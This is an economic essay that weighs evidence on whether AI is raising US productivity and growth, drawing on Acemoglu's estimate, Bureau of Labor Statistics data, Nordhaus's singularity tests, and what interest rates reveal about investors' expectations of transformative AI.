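*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% in total over ten years. This was lower than the ten-year estimate in an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was too high, because the experiments behind it had tested tasks that are easy to learn and easy to mark. Allowing for harder tasks, he put the gain below 0.53%.

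The weakest number is the 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, which asked when a firm would find it cheaper to install cameras and a custom-trained model than to go on paying people to look at things. A chatbot subscription costs far less than that. Changing the assumptions, but not the formula, gives very different results:

| Assumption | Tasks affected | Cost saving per task | Gain in total factor productivity over ten years |
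|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original figures | 4.6% | 15.4% | 0.7% |
| Firms use AI for every exposed task | 20% | 15.4% | 3.1% |
| The same, and AI saves twice as much labour | 20% | 30.8% | 6.2% |

The formula also covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks. It leaves out new drugs, proofs that nobody could find before, and any speedup of research. People who expect transformative AI care most about those effects, so Acemoglu's calculation is better as an estimate of what the chatbots of 2023 could do for office work than as a forecast for AI in general.

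Acemoglu's forecast is also harder to check than Goldman's. Spread over ten years, his gain is about 0.07 points a year. Total factor productivity in American business grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), so growth changed by ten times that amount from one year to the next. If Acemoglu is right, the gain will be too small to detect in national data. Goldman's effect would be large enough to see, but only once firms had adopted AI widely, and surveys in 2026 found that most had not.

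### American productivity since 2019

The table gives growth in output per hour outside farming. The growth figures for 2021 to 2023 and the hours worked from 2021 on are from the March 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In November, the Bureau revised its figures for productivity growth in 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Output per hour | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
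| 2019 | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 2020 | 5.4% | −7.7% |
| 2021 | 2.1% | 5.4% |
| 2022 | −1.5% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.4% |

US labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 0.9% over the three months, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is a better guide because quarterly figures vary a lot. Growth was 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1% in the second.

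The pandemic makes the trend hard to read. In 2020 restaurants, hotels and shops sent their staff home. Those jobs produce less per hour than most, so the average for the remaining workers rose. In 2022 businesses took on people much faster than their output grew, and productivity fell. Where one starts counting therefore decides what one finds:

- From 2022 to 2025, productivity grew by 2.5% a year.
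- From 2021 to 2025, it grew by 1.5% a year, the same as the average for 2007 to 2019.
- From 2019 to 2025, it grew by 2.2% a year.

Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration from the beginning of 2023 and puts productivity growth since then at 2.7%. That period begins right after the worst year in the table, so part of the gain is recovery. Counting from 2019 is fairer because it includes both the jump and the fall. Measured that way, productivity in 2025 was about 4% higher than it would have been if it had kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate of 1.5%.

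A 4% gain in six years is respectable but not unusual. Growth has averaged 2.1% a year since 1947, according to the August edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so recent growth is roughly a return to normal after a poor decade. In the yearly index that makes up FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a closely related series, growth averaged 3.1% a year from 1995 to 2004, when computers and the internet finally produced the gains Solow had looked for in vain. AI hasn't yet produced growth that fast. Growth in the same index was already rising before the pandemic, from 0.8% in 2016 to 2.3% in 2019, and language models can't have contributed to that.

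Single good years have misled people before. The index rose by 4.4% in 1992, then by 0.2% and 0.7% in the next two years. It rose by 4.4% again in 2009 and by 3.3% in 2010, and then fell. In each case firms had recently cut jobs, and for a year or two they got more out of the remaining workers.

The data also change after publication. In early 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown 2.3% in 2024. A year later it raised the estimate to 3.0%, mostly because better payroll records showed that people had worked fewer hours than first estimated, and by November 2026 the figure was 3.2%. The total revision of 0.9 points is larger than the gain Acemoglu expects from AI over ten years.

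### The dispute over the cause

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist behind the productivity J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's effect had become visible. He put 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. New payroll records had lowered the job count by about 400,000, while output held up. He thought businesses were coming out of the J-curve's dip and starting to see the benefits.

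The Bureau's annual figure, published three weeks later, was 2.2%. Brynjolfsson's number is closer to growth between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, which the Bureau first put at 2.8%. By August it had cut its estimate for the whole business sector from 2.8% to 2.5%. The revised figures are still consistent with the direction he described, but the size is smaller.

Brynjolfsson bet the economic historian Robert Gordon that productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Gordon doubts that new inventions will match those of the last century. Growth has averaged 2.2% so far, which puts Brynjolfsson well ahead, but the average includes a jump in 2020 that AI did not cause.

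Early surveys of AI use suggest an upper limit on how much of the productivity gain AI can explain. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that, as of August 2024, generative AI had raised labour productivity by a total of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Productivity was then about 3.6% above its pre-pandemic path, so AI would account for at most a quarter of the gap, and perhaps only a thirtieth. The share may be higher now that the tools are better and more widely used, but most of the gap opened before they could have mattered much.

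National productivity figures reflect many changes at once, so comparing industries can help show whether AI is behind a rise. If it is, productivity should have risen fastest where people use AI most. In 2025, economists at the St. Louis Fed, working with Bick, Blandin and Deming, found that industries whose workers reported saving more time with generative AI had also seen productivity growth speed up more compared with its pace before the pandemic.

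This is better evidence than the national total, but it doesn't settle the question. The heaviest users are software, finance and professional services. Software firms hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then laid people off, which raises output per hour with or without AI. Industries that are already good at adopting new technology also tend to adopt AI early. A convincing test would need something that led some firms but not others to adopt AI for reasons unrelated to their prospects, as the staged rollout did for the customer support agents.

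#### Data centres

Building the machines that run AI adds to output whether or not anyone benefits from using them. In September 2025 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4% of American output but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Without that investment, he estimated, the economy would have grown at a rate of 0.1%.

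Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more, a caution that people who quote the 92% often omit. The calculation also leaves out imports. When a company fills a data centre with servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add the cost to investment and then subtract it as an import, so the purchase adds much less to national output than to investment.

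ColoradoBiz's *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised* reports that economists credited AI investment for strong output late in 2025 while hiring slowed. That output reflects companies' spending on AI and does not yet show whether AI makes its users more productive.

Total factor productivity helps to separate the two, because it takes out the contribution of extra equipment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides labour productivity growth into three parts:

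| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |
| A more experienced or better-educated workforce | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Total factor productivity | 1.5 points | 0.8 points |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **3.0%** | **2.2%** |

(These use the March figures, and the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) If firms had started to harvest the gains from AI in 2025, one would expect the third row to rise, but it nearly halved. The 2025 estimate is preliminary and based on less detail than the others, and a single year is weak evidence either way. Total factor productivity grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019 and 1.3% from 2000 to 2007.

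#### Immigration and weak hiring

Immigration to the United States rose steeply in the early 2020s and fell steeply in 2025. Many new arrivals take low-paid work, so a fall in their number can raise average output per hour even if no worker becomes more productive. Suppose 90 workers each produce $80 an hour and ten each produce $30, for an average of $75. If five of the ten leave and the others' output stays the same, the average rises to about $77.40, a gain of 3.2%.

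The workforce row in the table allows a partial check. If low-paid workers had been leaving the workforce quickly, the Bureau's measure of its make-up should have risen unusually fast. It grew by 0.6% in both 2024 and 2025, close to its usual 0.5%. The measure uses age, education and sex but not country of birth, so it would miss some of the change, though probably not most of it. Surveys may also undercount recent immigrants. The output of the people they miss still enters the accounts but their hours may not, which would make productivity look too high.

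Weak hiring best fits the productivity figures for 2024 and 2025, when output kept growing while hours worked hardly changed. But this doesn't explain why firms weren't hiring. They may have been using AI in place of new staff, but they may also have had too many employees left over from 2022 or been nervous about tariffs and interest rates. Few of the firms that used AI told the Census Bureau that it had changed their staffing, which counts against AI as the main reason, at least up to early 2026.

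### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

Productivity growth might look normal even in the early stages of an explosion in economic growth. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, tried to work out what those early stages would look like. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* first appeared in 2015 and was published in a journal in 2021. By "singularity" he meant a point after which computing and AI make economic growth speed up without limit.

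In his analysis, the crucial question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs to the economy, above all human labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues put at 0.25 for AI and programmers. The table uses the same kind of formula as their case, with equal weights for machines and people and a fixed amount of labour. It compares an elasticity of 0.25 with one of 2, at which machines replace people easily.

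| Amount of machine work | Output if the elasticity is 0.25 | Output if the elasticity is 2 | Workers' share of income if the elasticity is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.26 | 4.3 | 24% |
| 100 | 1.26 | 30 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1.26 | 266 | 3% |

When the elasticity is 0.25, people remain the bottleneck, as with the programmers. When it is above 1, output keeps rising as machine work increases. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but wages still rise. With 100 units of machine work, output is 30 times as large and workers get 9% of it, so each earns five and a half times what they did at the start.

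Nordhaus derived a set of signs from this reasoning and checked them against American data. Most were absent. A few, such as capital's growing share of income, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that he put any crossing point many decades off. He concluded that the singularity was not near. The Bureau's recent releases allow a rough update for five of the signs.

| If a singularity were approaching | What the American data show |
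|---|---|
| Productivity growth should keep speeding up | Total factor productivity growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025 |
| Labour's share of income should fall | 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Capital should grow faster and faster compared with output | Capital and output grew at almost the same rate from 2019 to 2025 |
| Information technology should make up more and more of capital | Software and research contributed 1.6 of the 2.7 points of capital growth in 2024, against 1.4 of 3.0 in 2019, but computing and communications equipment contributed less |
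| Wages should rise faster and faster | Hourly pay rose 1.0% more than prices in the year to the third quarter of 2026 |

Only labour's share of income clearly points towards a singularity, and it had been falling since about 2000, well before generative AI. Software and research give weak support, and the other measures are what an ordinary economy would show. The third row is the most informative, because an economy in which machines do more and more of the work has to accumulate machines. Capital grew about 0.7% a year faster than output from 1990 to 2007, but has grown slightly more slowly than output since 2019.

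The detailed figures for capital end in 2024, before the largest data centre projects, so this row could change quickly. Because the tests depend on what has already happened, they would give little warning if AI went from doing little of the economy's work to doing most of it within a few years, a scenario that worries people like Yudkowsky.

### What interest rates would do if investors expected transformative AI

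Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for a measure that reacts in advance. In January 2023, six weeks after ChatGPT's release, they argued in *AGI and the EMH* that if investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, long-term real interest rates would already be high. (The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. A real interest rate is the rate after taking off inflation.)

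Someone who expects to be ten times richer in twenty years has little reason to save today and a good reason to borrow. If nearly everyone expects this, few people want to lend and many want to borrow, so the interest rate has to rise until lending matches borrowing.

Economists write this as the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the yearly growth of people's spending, ρ is impatience (how much less people value the same pleasure a year from now), and σ is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If σ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the money. The rule follows from comparing spending a dollar now with saving it for a year. A saved dollar becomes 1 + r dollars, but each is worth less to the saver, by a factor of 1 + ρ for the wait and about 1 + σg for being richer. The saver is indifferent between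 the two choices when the interest just makes up for both the wait and being richer.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, ordinary growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth in writing about AI, gives 31%. If σ is 2, the two rates are 5% and 61%.

Chow and his co-authors pointed out that expecting a disaster would also raise interest rates. People who think that AI may kill everyone have less reason to save for a future they may not live to enjoy, so a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about 5 percentage points to ρ and to the interest rate. High rates therefore wouldn't show which outcome investors expected, but low rates would suggest that they expected neither soon.

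When they wrote, the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of about 1.5%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within those thirty years, and that anyone who disagreed should borrow cheaply or bet against long-term bonds.

#### How much a small chance would show

The argument is strong against near-certainty but much weaker against a moderate chance. A bond that pays $1 in thirty years illustrates this. In this example, ρ is 1%, σ is 1, and growth is 2% for the first ten years. Growth then either stays at 2% or, with some probability, jumps to 30% for the remaining twenty.

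| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

If growth jumps, people end up about 230 times richer, and the dollar from the bond is worth almost nothing to them. Savers therefore value the bond almost entirely for what it pays if growth doesn't jump. As a result, a one-in-four chance of a jump raises the interest rate by only one percentage point, and a change in central bank policy could easily do the same.

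The actual rise falls in that range. By the end of 2025 the thirty-year real rate was about 2.6%, roughly a percentage point higher than when Chow and his co-authors wrote. The ten-year real rate rose from about −1% at the start of 2022 to about 1.5% in November 2022, reached about 2.5% in October 2023, and was just under 2% at the end of 2025. The steepest part of the rise came before ChatGPT was released, while the Federal Reserve was raising rates to fight inflation, and governments have borrowed heavily since. Real rates are still the right ones to watch, because inflation raises ordinary interest rates whatever people think of AI, and American consumer prices rose by nearly 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

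To isolate the effect of AI, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) examined American bond yields around the major model releases of 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks. Under the Ramsey rule, this implies that investors on balance either lowered their expectations of growth or came to see both extreme abundance and catastrophe as slightly less likely. The evidence is limited because there were few releases and other news came out in the same weeks, but one would expect yields to rise if each new model had brought investors closer to believing in explosive growth.

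The bond market is a fallible guide to AI's future effects. The growth in the formula is growth in the spending of people who buy bonds. If they expect AI to enrich a few shareholders and eliminate their own jobs, they may save more, which pushes rates down. Bets on explosive growth are also unattractive because investors would receive the winnings when they were already rich, and nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. Investors may also be slow to anticipate AI progress, as AI researchers and professional forecasters were.

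#### Borrowing to build AI

AI can also raise interest rates even if nobody expects it to transform the economy. Data centres are expensive, and technology companies that used to fund their investments from profits have begun to borrow. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in a single sale in October 2025. When large borrowers compete for the same savings, lenders can charge higher rates to everyone, including homebuyers and governments.

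A half-point rise in interest rates would be hard to interpret, because companies can borrow heavily to build data centres without expecting explosive growth. They only have to believe that a data centre will earn more than the loan costs, as railway companies believed of their tracks. The size of the rise is the best clue, because heavy borrowing might add some tenths of a point, while a firm expectation of 30% growth would add tens of points. It also matters when rates rise and on which bonds. Borrowing to build data centres should affect rates during construction, whereas a growth explosion expected in, say, 2040 should raise the rate on thirty-year bonds and barely change the rate on five-year bonds.
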